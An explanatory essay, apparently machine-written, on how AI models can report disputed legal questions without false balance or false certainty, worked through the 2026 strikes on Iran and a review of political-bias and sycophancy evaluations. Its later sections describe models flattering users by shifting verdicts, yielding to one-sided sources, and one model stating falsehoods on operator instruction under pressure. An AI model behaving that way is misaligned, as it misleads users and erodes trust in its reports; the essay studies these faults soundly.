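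Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. People generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. This may be partly because a guess at the meaning of "at least 90%" has far more room to be too low than too high. Again, people came closer to the intended meaning and were better at telling the terms apart when the sentence included numbers.

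An accurately worded answer can still create false balance in readers' minds. Someone who reads that a war was "very likely illegal" may think lawyers are more divided than they are. If a count were available, "Of the governments that took a legal position, 40 called it illegal and 3 called it lawful" would leave less room for this mistake. But even exact counts can still mislead readers, as Koehler's experiments showed.

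Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust an assistant less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested a similar worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They gave people figures, such as unemployment statistics, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words, while a numerical range barely reduced it. The study used statistics, and people may be less forgiving of uncertainty in a verdict on a war.

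### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Clear wording helps only if the confidence behind it is justified. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Users mostly judge confidence from a model's tone, which may not match the model's internal probabilities.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied that mismatch in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. They showed people models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped people judge how likely the answers were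 to be correct. A long, fluent account of the law on intervention may therefore sound more certain than the model has reason to be, even if it contains no word like "clearly".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame part of the problem on scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they point out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits doubt. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting this many points for a wrong answer:

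t / (1 − t)

If the threshold is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9), or −1, if it answers, so it does better by responding "I don't know." With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold.

Such scoring needs an answer key, and a disputed legal question has none. A test can still score the model's claims about opinion on the question. For example, "specialists are split on whether a state may strike an armed group in a weak country" can be right or wrong, and a model can be very confident of it without being confident about the law.

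The studies of legal questions tested models that developers have since replaced, so the error rates they found are weak evidence about current models. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models about American court cases. The models gave false answers at least 58% of the time, were poor at predicting when they would do so, and often accepted a user's mistaken legal assumption.

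In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models the facts and both sides' arguments from 500 real legal disputes and asked who should win. When they repeated the same question, each model sometimes chose the other side. A user who asks once sees only one of those verdicts, and the model may argue it very confidently. Developers can test for this instability by asking a question many times, and should distrust words like "clearly" when the verdict keeps changing. This test won't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

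### Rewriting a vague paragraph

Suppose a user asks whether humanitarian intervention is legal, and the assistant replies:

> "The legality of humanitarian intervention is complex and contested. Some argue that it may be permissible in certain circumstances, while others maintain that it could potentially violate international law. State practice continues to evolve, and much depends on the facts of each case."

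The user learns almost nothing from this, though none of it is plainly false. "Some" and "others" could each mean three people or most of the world's governments, and readers will probably assume that the sides are about equal. The answer should begin with the weight of opinion. Experiments on science news suggest that readers will notice and use this information.

The assistant should also name the people who hold the minority view and give their main reason. Writing "Britain and some scholars, such as Christopher Greenwood" instead of "some argue" lets a user check the claim. Without the reason, the minority looks merely stubborn, and a user who later hears the argument may think the assistant hid it. The majority view should get more space, but the proportions need not be exact, because even a view with little support may take a full sentence to explain.

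The vague reply puts its hedges in the wrong places. "May be permissible" and "could potentially violate" cast doubt on everything, including the settled point that the Security Council can authorize such an operation. Goldsmith placed his hedges better in his advice of 7 March. He attached one doubt to the meaning of resolution 1441 and another to the evidence about Iraq's conduct, so Blair could see that better evidence would resolve only the second. When an assistant writes "arguably" or "potentially", it should check which claim is uncertain and move the hedge there, or delete it if none is.

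A writer who says "state practice continues to evolve" suggests that the answer might change, but doesn't say what would change it. Goldsmith was more specific about this too. He wrote that the argument would fail without strong evidence that Iraq had not complied. Anyone who knew this could have reconsidered the legal case after the invasion, when the intelligence about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong. They might not have changed their minds, since Blair still argues that Iraq's failure to cooperate fully was itself a breach, but they would have known that the question was whether Iraq had complied.

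A better reply would be:

> "Most governments and most international lawyers say that a state may not use force to stop atrocities in another country without that country's consent or the UN Security Council's authorization. The UN Charter bans force, and a new exception would need general acceptance by states. This exception lacks that acceptance because the Group of 77, which includes about two thirds of the world's governments, has repeatedly rejected it. Britain and a minority of scholars, such as Christopher Greenwood, say that force is lawful as a last resort to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Greenwood points to interventions that few governments opposed, such as those in Liberia in 1990 and northern Iraq in 1991. The answer could change if many more governments claimed this right as law and few objected."

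This is more than twice as long as the vague reply, and some users will want less. Rothman advises lawyers to ask why a client needs an opinion before deciding on its form, and an assistant can do the same. A student writing an essay needs the whole paragraph, while someone checking a headline may need only one sentence: "Most governments and international lawyers consider it illegal without Security Council authorization, but Britain and some scholars disagree." If the assistant must cut more, it should drop the names and keep "most", because "It is illegal" would leave out the doubt, as happened with Goldsmith's advice.

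## A worked answer: were the 2026 strikes on Iran lawful?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The first attacks killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states. Most international lawyers who have commented consider the attack on Iran illegal, but some specialists accept the two governments' legal argument. An assistant has to describe this lopsided disagreement to users who may have strong feelings about the war.

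The answer should also give the date of the strikes, since "the strikes on Iran" could mean those of June 2025. It should also separate whether the decision to attack was lawful from whether each side fought lawfully. Iranian officials say that a strike on a primary school in Minab killed at least 175 people. That strike could be a war crime even if the decision to attack was lawful.

### The facts that matter for the law

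The Security Council had not authorized the attack and Iran had not consented to it, so self-defence was the only recognized legal ground left. The earlier fighting matters in deciding whether it applied. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, both times after Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or Iran's allies. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and on 22 June the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A ceasefire stopped the fighting two days later.

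D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, finds that the United States and Iran were not actively fighting just before February 2026. According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, the attack followed a third round of Oman-mediated indirect talks between the two countries, and preparations for more talks in Vienna were under way.

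Outsiders know less about Iran's weapons. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, which it could have enriched to weapons grade within days. After the strikes, it expelled the international inspectors, and the head of their agency could no longer say for certain where the uranium was.

### The governments' case at its strongest

Both governments wrote to the Security Council on 10 March. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz said that the United States was defending itself and Israel. He called the operation the "latest stage" of an armed conflict that Iran had chosen, and cited more than 100 attacks by Iran and its allied militias on American personnel and facilities in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024. He also said that the United States had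 tried diplomacy and Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, also relied on a continuing conflict in a letter that *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) quotes at length. He added that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes would soon have reached a stage where Israel could no longer defend itself effectively. Lawyers call this the "last window of opportunity" argument. Its supporters say a threat can be imminent even if the attack is some way off, provided the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it.

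Reed Rubinstein, the U.S. State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest statement on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Rubinstein argued that Iran's attacks had started an armed conflict with Israel by 2024 at the latest, and that Israel had a right to defend itself and had asked the United States to help. Rubinstein said the June 2025 ceasefire only paused the conflict, because all sides kept preparing to fight and the talks failed. In Rubinstein's view, a state already fighting in self-defence does not have to show before each new operation that another attack is imminent. It also does not have to show again that force is necessary and proportionate, although Rubinstein thought this operation would pass both tests.

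The argument has some appeal, because otherwise an enemy could use each ceasefire to rearm in safety. It also predates the 2026 strikes. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations (2025) described the June fighting as part of a longer conflict, and an account of Israel's legal position in the journal *JUSTICE* made the same argument about that operation.

Neither government relied on humanitarian intervention as its legal ground, although Iranian forces had killed thousands of protesters in January. An assistant can leave that doctrine out unless the user raises it.

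### The step on which the dispute turns

The main legal question is whether an existing armed conflict removes the need to justify a new attack. Critics say Rubinstein has confused two bodies of law. The Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners and civilians, apply as soon as there is an "armed conflict". The threshold is very low so that people are protected early, and the capture of one soldier can be enough to meet it. The right of self-defence depends instead on an "armed attack".

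Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), a reply to Rubinstein, uses Ukraine to illustrate the problem. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict after Russia seized Crimea, but nobody would argue that this made the 2022 invasion lawful. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rubinstein's rule covers only a state that began fighting lawfully. But it shows that an existing conflict proves little until someone establishes who started it, and Rubinstein gave more than one date for the start.

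Rubinstein's main authority is a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan. Egan was talking about armed groups, not states, and said only that a state need not reassess whether an attack is imminent, not that it could stop asking whether force was necessary.

Ken Watkin, once the senior military lawyer in the Canadian forces, accepts much of the governments' case but disagrees with Rubinstein here. In Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he argues that the strikes are best seen as continuing an existing conflict. But he favours a theory, which he traces partly to Christopher Greenwood, that force must remain necessary and proportionate throughout a war. He thinks the American case is most open to challenge on this point because the government's reasons were unclear and kept changing.

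The claim that the conflict never ended also has a factual problem. Rubinstein wrote that no party had declared an end to the fighting. But President Trump announced its "Official END" on social media in June 2025, and in October the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that it said Trump had ended. These statements make it harder to argue that everyone knew the war was still on, although neither was a peace treaty.

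Rubinstein said the United States was not relying on imminence, so the dispute over that term matters more for Israel's case. The legal scholar Susan Breau told The Times of Israel that academics disagree about what imminence means, but that there seemed to be no evidence of an imminent threat from Iran. Someone who accepts the "last window" test still has to show that the window was closing. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Iran would have too many missiles and drones to stop in "about a year or a year and a half", which seems to leave time for more talks. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, denies in *Illegal U.S.-Israel Attacks Not Justifiable on Nonproliferation Grounds* (2026) that there was any imminent nuclear threat.

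| Step in the argument | What is disputed in law | What is disputed in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Had Iran carried out an armed attack? | Whether smaller attacks can add up to one, and when a militia's attack counts as Iran's | Which militia attacks Iran directed or joined |
| Was the earlier conflict still going on? | Whether this removes the need for a new justification | Whether the ceasefire had ended the fighting or only paused it |
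| Was another attack imminent? | Whether a closing "last window" is enough | How far Iran had rebuilt its nuclear and missile programmes |
| Was force necessary? | Whether a state must meet this test again for each operation | Whether further talks could have worked |

The two governments need to be right about both the law and the facts. An assistant that says only "it depends how you define self-defence" leaves out the factual questions in the right-hand column, where the public evidence for the governments' case is weak.

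### What international lawyers have said

Within three days, the president of the American Society of International Law condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter and noted that Trump had offered no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack (*Presidential Statement Regarding the Use of Force Against Iran*, 2026). Michael Scharf, president of the International Law Association's American Branch, reached the same conclusion (*Statement of the President of the American Branch*, 2026). On 31 March the Institute of International Law (2026), whose members come from many countries, repeated its view that the law gives no right of "preventive" self-defence when no attack has occurred or is manifestly imminent.

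On 2 April more than 100 experts based in the United States published an open letter on Just Security saying the strikes had "clearly violated" the Charter. They relied mainly on the lack of any evidence that Iran posed an imminent threat. They wrote nearly three weeks before Rubinstein, so an assistant should not present their letter as an answer to his fuller argument.

These statements overlap. The signatories listed in The Wire include Scharf and Oona Hathaway, the president-elect of the American Society, but the letter also cites both officers' views as evidence that other experts agree. Besides law professors, the signatories include a sociologist and several heads of campaigning organizations. The two presidents did not poll their members. Scharf consulted his board but reported no vote, whereas in January the board had voted 30 to 0 to condemn the American intervention in Venezuela.

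Some of the signatures on the letter are better evidence than the total number, because they come from people who had been more willing than many colleagues to accept a state's reasons for using force. Harold Koh tentatively defended the 2017 strikes on Syria, and Michael Schmitt, a specialist in military law, had been open to the argument that Israel's June 2025 operation was lawful. Both signed, rejecting the reasons given for the 2026 strikes.

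Lawyers who sympathize with the strikes also admit that most of the profession considers them unlawful. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli scholars, describe a "broad consensus" on illegality in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They had considered the June 2025 operation part of Israel's defence against a continuing attack. They found the 2026 strikes harder to justify because ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. Their estimate of professional opinion deserves some weight, because people seldom exaggerate how many experts disagree with a position they would like to defend.

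The main scholarly defence is *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), on a blog run by Charles Dunlap, a former US military lawyer now at Duke University. It argues that the conflict had never ended and, alternatively, that Iran posed an imminent threat under the "last window" test. It claims only that these grounds "plausibly justify" the strikes, and concedes that a "large segment" of legal academics disagree. It also quotes Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, two law professors who think the American right of self-defence continues until Iran can no longer attack or no longer wants to.

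### What governments have said

Governments were more divided than lawyers, but many avoided the legal question. Russia and China condemned the strikes at the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Canada and Australia supported American action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon but did not call it lawful.

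Over the following days several allies became more critical. Spain and Italy denied that the operation was lawful, and France criticized it while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the operation "inconsistent with international law". Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister said that it did not comply with international norms but was "justified for global security", so an assistant would be wrong to count Belgium among the governments that thought the strikes lawful.

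On 11 March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours in a resolution that did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. This omission is weak evidence that the strikes were lawful, because the United States could have vetoed any criticism of itself, and a government can condemn missile attacks on Bahrain without approving the bombing of Tehran. JNS's *War against Iran* (2026), an opinion article, nevertheless treats the omission as support for the strikes' legality.

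### How firmly an assistant can put it

An assistant can say with high confidence that most international lawyers who have commented publicly consider the strikes illegal. It cannot give a percentage, because nobody seems to have surveyed the profession. Most of the named experts work in the United States, and government lawyers rarely publish their doubts. A survey of the whole profession might find a larger or smaller majority, but an even split would be surprising, since non-Western governments were generally more critical than Western ones.

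It should be a little less confident that the strikes *were* illegal. A hundred lawyers who read the same public record will share any error in it, and D'Alessandra accepts that new information could still emerge. For now, "probably unlawful, on the public evidence" is a fair verdict.

### Three short answers

Each answer below covers the same five points in the same order, so that the lines can be compared. This one creates false balance:

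> (1) The legality of the strikes is debated. (2) The United States and Israel say they acted in self-defence, while Iran calls the attack aggression. (3) Many legal experts believe the strikes violated the UN Charter, but others argue that they were justified. (4) Governments are divided too, with Russia and China condemning the strikes and Canada and Australia supporting them. (5) The answer depends on how broadly you interpret the right of self-defence.

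This one creates false certainty:

> (1) No, the strikes were illegal, and there is no serious argument to the contrary. (2) The United States and Israel claimed self-defence, but Iran had never attacked either of them. (3) International lawyers are unanimous, as more than 100 of them confirmed in an open letter. (4) The rest of the world condemned the attack. (5) No new evidence could change this.

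A sound answer might read:

> (1) The strikes of 28 February 2026 were probably unlawful. Most international lawyers who have commented think so, and on the public evidence they have the stronger case. (2) The United States and Israel say they were still defending themselves in a conflict that Iran had started and that the June 2025 ceasefire had only paused. Israel adds that it was about to lose its last chance to stop a threat to its existence. (3) Most lawyers reply that only an actual or imminent Iranian attack could justify new force, and that nobody has published evidence of one. A minority, including some former military lawyers, accepts the argument that the conflict was continuing. (4) Some governments called the strikes illegal, while others supported their aims, mostly without saying that the strikes were lawful. (5) Evidence that Iran was about to attack would strengthen the case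 for the strikes. This answer reflects statements published up to late April 2026.

| Line | Falsely balanced | Falsely certain | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verdict | "Hotly debated" describes the argument but not which side has more support | The "no" is defensible, but a serious argument does exist | Gives a verdict, says whose view it reflects and dates the strikes |
| 2. The governments' case | Sets the attackers against Iran, as if expert opinion divided in the same way, and leaves out their reasoning | Wrong, because Iran fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024 | States the argument in terms that Rubinstein and Sa'ar would recognize |
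| 3. Lawyers | "Many" and "others" could be equal groups | An open letter cannot show unanimity, and Dunlap's blog disproves it | Says which group is larger and gives each side's reason |
| 4. Governments | Treats political support as a legal opinion and misses Carney's later statement | Wrong, because Australia and others supported the strikes | Separates support for the aims from claims about the law |
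| 5. What could change the answer | Mentions only the disputed law and ignores the missing evidence | Rules out secret intelligence that nobody outside government has seen | Names the fact that would matter and says how recent the information is |

The falsely certain answer opens with the better word, but a user who repeated the rest to an informed opponent would quickly lose the argument.

If a user wants only one sentence, the answer could be "Most international lawyers who have commented say the strikes were illegal, though the two governments and a minority of specialists say they were lawful self-defence."

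### A question on which lawyers are split

Suppose the user asks instead whether a state may strike an armed group in a country that cannot stop it. The answer should not open with a verdict:

> International lawyers are split on this. They agree that the victim may defend itself against the host country if the group's attack legally counts as that country's own. If it does not, some say the victim may still strike the group when the host is unwilling or unable to stop it, because a state must be able to stop an attack whoever carries it out. Others say that a country that has attacked nobody does not have to accept foreign bombing, and that powerful states would abuse such a right. Support for allowing these strikes has grown since 2001, but many governments have taken no clear position. Both sides agree that any force must be necessary and proportionate.

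This answer reports the split in its first sentence and gives the two positions about equal space. It states the agreed rules before and after the dispute so the user does not conclude that everything is uncertain. It does not mention missing evidence, because the disagreement is about the rule itself and new facts would not resolve it.

An assistant should word the sentence about growing support carefully. Watkin lists three sets of expert principles, from 2005, 2010 and 2024, that recognize a right to act against armed groups. He also quotes David Kretzmer's 2013 judgement that the requirement to attribute a group's attack to a state was "no longer the majority view". But Watkin helped write the 2024 text, and Claus Kress still saw no consensus in 2019. An assistant could mention Kretzmer's estimate to a user who wants more detail, but it should not present the estimate as settling the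 question.

The two sample questions are also easy to confuse. Ku's *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality* includes the "unwilling or unable" argument among the plausible defences of the strikes on Iran. But the militias that attacked Americans operated mainly in Iraq and Syria. If those countries could not stop them, the United States might be justified in striking the militias there. To justify bombing Iran, it would have to show that Iran was responsible for the attacks.

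### When the user has taken a side

One user writes, "My family in Haifa spent nights in a shelter. Surely Israel had the right to do this?" Another writes, "My cousin died in Tehran. This was a war crime, wasn't it?" An assistant that answered yes to both would be showing *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

Both users should get the same account of the law, but it can start in different places. The assistant can acknowledge to the first user that Iran did fire missiles at Israel and explain how Israel uses those attacks in its argument. It can then say that most lawyers reject that argument, and why. It can tell the second user that most lawyers consider the decision to attack illegal, but that "war crime" usually refers to how a side fights, so the answer depends on the strike that killed the cousin.

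An assistant can treat two loaded questions fairly while correcting one more than the other. If someone asks, "Why did America start an illegal war?", the assistant can note in a clause that Washington disputes the illegality and then discuss the motives. But it has to correct the premise to answer "Why do people object to a lawful war?", because the objectors' main reason is that they think the war was unlawful.

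A law student who has to defend the strikes in a mock trial has asked for advocacy, not an assessment. The assistant should write the best case it can, probably following Rubinstein, and warn once that the other side will attack the claim about necessity.

### When the user asks what the assistant thinks

If its developer's rules allow an opinion, the assistant could say:

> I think the legal case against the strikes is stronger. I have seen no public evidence that Iran was about to attack, and more talks were planned. Secret intelligence could change my view. Whether the strikes were right is a separate question that depends partly on how you weigh the danger from Iran against the harm done by the war and by breaking the rule. I'd rather not take a side on that, but I can give you the best arguments for each.

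If the rules forbid even a legal opinion, the assistant can still report what most lawyers think.

Keeping the moral question separate also makes governments' reactions easier to understand. Shany and Cohen suggest that some Western governments may be returning to the "illegal but legitimate" position that others took on Kosovo. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, replying in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), reject the idea that the law must change to suit those governments.

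### When the events are newer than the model

A model whose training data ended in late 2025 would know about the June 2025 strikes but not those of 2026. D'Alessandra reports that experts were divided over whether the facts in June met the "last window" test. If the model assumed that they reacted in the same way to the new attack, it would create false balance. It should search for recent statements before answering, and if it cannot search, it should say so:

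> My information ends before February 2026, so I can't tell you how lawyers or governments reacted to these strikes. If the Security Council did not authorize them and Iran did not consent, they could be lawful only as self-defence. Most lawyers would look for an Iranian attack that had already happened or was about to happen. If you tell me what reasons the two governments gave, I can explain how lawyers would assess them.

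This is better than insisting that the strikes never happened, or answering about June 2025 without telling the user.

A search can also return outdated information. On 28 February, it would have shown Canada supporting the strikes, but not Carney's later legal criticism. In early March, it would have shown Rubio saying that the United States had acted partly because Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. Rubio later withdrew that explanation. An assistant should therefore look for each government's latest statement and give its date.

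It should also check important details against original records. The Center for Israel Education (2026) says the Security Council's 11 March vote was unanimous, but JNS reports 13 votes in favour, with China and Russia abstaining.

The lawfulness of later fighting is a separate question. Iran used force again on 7 June 2026 and said it was responding to Israeli violations of a ceasefire. An assistant cannot settle that claim by citing who attacked whom in February.

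## Testing whether AI models avoid both errors

Someone who knows the law can tell the sound answer about Iran from the falsely balanced and falsely certain ones. A developer can't ask a lawyer to read every answer, so it needs a test it can repeat on each new model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of political bias, and other researchers have measured how models react to users who express doubt and to one-sided sources. These tests catch some relevant faults, but none checks whether an answer accurately conveys how much experts disagree.

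### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two requests in each pair cover the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. Some pairs ask for persuasive essays, others for funny stories or assessments of the evidence.

Another model then grades the two replies together. The replies count as even-handed if both are helpful and they are similar in depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused to answer.

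In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Even Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views most often, did so in only 46% of its replies.

Newer Claude models score slightly higher. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing Mythos 5.1's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

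The highest reported even-handedness score is 99%, for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It comes from Anthropic's October post on the American midterm elections, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated website The Stochastic Parrot. The website could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic's run used, which model graded it or how large the margin of error was. It then ran its own test with 36 mirrored pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small can't confirm a rate of 99%, because even a model that passed all 36 pairs might have a true rate of only about 90%.

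### OpenAI's five faults

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from angry liberal to angry conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angry conservative version says the country is "being invaded".

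A grading model looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without a good reason

It then gives the answer a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The older model o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote as a guide scored above zero. Answers showed little bias when the questions were neutral and more when they were angry, with angry liberal questions having the largest effect.

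These scores are for models from 2025, tested without web search. The lack of search is a serious gap for questions about a recent war, because the answer depends heavily on which sources the model finds.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses are not about politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share is similar, up to about one in 600 of its political responses could show signs of bias. That is still rare, but the estimate depends on how OpenAI defines bias.

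### What a perfect score can hide

Suppose one user asks for the best case that Russia's annexation of Crimea was lawful, and another asks for the best case that it was unlawful. A model that writes two equally polished essays rightly gets full marks for even-handedness, because both users asked for advocacy.

Suppose the users ask how strong the legal evidence is for each conclusion. An accurate model would answer that the evidence for lawfulness is weak and the evidence against it is strong. Anthropic's grader checks whether both replies present similarly strong evidence, so it could mark this pair down for being accurate. A model that made the two cases look equally strong would score perfectly, even though it had created false balance.

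Anthropic could reply that it chose politically contentious topics, on which both sides often have real evidence, and that it separately wants Claude to be accurate. But a topic can divide voters without dividing experts, as climate change does in the United States. The measure of opposing perspectives has a similar weakness, because it rewards a model for including an objection regardless of how many experts share it.

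False certainty can also go unnoticed when a model treats both sides equally. For example, a model might mislead both supporters and opponents of a war by telling them that international lawyers are unanimous about its legality when they aren't.

OpenAI's definition is better in one respect, because it counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate views exist. The grader still has to decide which questions those are, and the definition doesn't specify how much weight each view should get. So an answer on humanitarian intervention that gave Britain's argument half the space might score as well as one that included the fact that most governments reject it.

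A good score for even-handedness is also weak evidence of honesty. Anthropic's September document reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed an operator's instructions to state something false that seemed fairly harmless.

### Users who doubt settled science

The users from Haifa and Tehran in the previous section each wanted a particular answer. A sycophantic model might please such users by changing its verdict, or by claiming instead that experts disagree. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for the second behaviour in three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon collected 135,000 single replies and counted phrases that asserted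 the scientific consensus, hedged it or presented two balanced sides.

None of the models showed false balance in these single exchanges. On climate change, Llama used almost three times as many assertive phrases with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen became somewhat more assertive and softened its tone, while Mistral hardly changed. Concerned users had almost no effect, so the models were not just reacting to emotion.

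Cheon also trained simple classifiers to detect strong user scepticism from each model's internal activity. The classifiers were perfectly accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral. Mistral may therefore have seemed firm because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. If so, anyone judging it by its answers alone would wrongly conclude that it had resisted pressure.

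Longer conversations on climate change gave different results. Over five turns of growing scepticism, Qwen's answers lost the most firmness overall. Llama's average barely changed because it stated scientific facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. Mistral became more assertive.

The most worrying result came from single exchanges about vaccines, in which Llama rebutted myths less firmly when the user was strongly sceptical, although it rebutted climate myths more firmly with such users. The change was small, and firmness was measured by counting phrases, so a calm and effective correction could look weak. The models are also much smaller than the assistants most people use now.

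Becoming firmer when a user expresses doubt, as Llama does, is appropriate on climate change but might lead a model to false certainty on contested questions. For example, lawyers are split on whether international law forbids strikes on an armed group in a state too weak to stop it, so a model shouldn't become firmer when a user doubts that it does. Cheon's main results can't show whether a model that behaves like Llama would make this error, because they come only from questions with settled answers.

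### Arguments in the sources

A model that searches the web often answers after reading several articles. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how far such material changes a model's position. They took 107 debates from an Encyclopedia Britannica website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and reworded the questions neutrally. They then asked each model to choose a side when given no arguments, arguments for one side only, three times as many arguments for one side as for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all 107 questions and four others answered the ten most divisive ones.

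When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it took the negative side every time. When they added a single argument in favour, it did so only 6.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83% of trials that included no arguments, but stopped refusing when given any arguments, even balanced ones.

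Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can "easily sway" a model, but their average scores suggest a weaker effect. The five models that answered every question scored between 5.2 and 7.1 out of 100 for "open-mindedness", a scale that counts a shift only if the model's usual answer flips. By their formula, a model that switched sides completely whenever most of the arguments opposed it, and otherwise kept its answer, would score at most about 33. On a typical question, the supplied arguments therefore changed the models' answers much less than in the health insurance example.

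One debate was about the American military's use of drone strikes. When given no arguments, Llama 3.1 8B strongly supported the strikes and Grok 3 mini strongly opposed them, so the view a user heard could depend on which assistant they chose. This is the closest the study comes to the law on the use of force, but it tested which position the models took, not whether they could report how lawyers disagree.

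Triedman and Shmatikov chose questions of opinion, so they do not say how easily a model should change its position. The standard is clearer when a model reports what experts think. An essay by Harold Koh, for example, is weak evidence of what most lawyers think. If a model says that most lawyers consider humanitarian intervention illegal, reading Koh's essay should improve its account of the minority's reasons but hardly change its claim about the majority. A representative survey of lawyers should change that claim if the survey's results contradict it.

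### Demands for a yes or a no

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ten topics, including abortion, the angles of a triangle and whether the Second World War was justified. Each prompt began with the user's belief. Some prompts then included an instruction to focus on evidence for or against that belief, and others did not. Every prompt ended with a request for a yes or no and a brief explanation.

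When the prompt told them which side to support, the models gave the matching answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the topic. The rate was 77% for the Second World War and 75% even for the claim that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, where some models defended a "no" by citing the geometry of curved surfaces. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instruction most often (84%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least often (59%).

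Stating a belief without an instruction had much less effect. The models agreed with the user between 43% and 57% of the time, and a model that ignored the belief would agree 50% of the time. The tendency to agree was statistically significant on four of the ten topics, including the Second World War, where the agreement rate reached 56.5%. Giving the models more time to reason made no meaningful difference.

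The smaller effect is better evidence of sycophancy, because when a user asks for evidence supporting their own view, a matching answer may only show that the model followed instructions. The models were also prompted for a simple verdict, which explains why at most 11% of replies in any group avoided a yes or a no. That low rate does not show that models would give simple verdicts without being asked for them.

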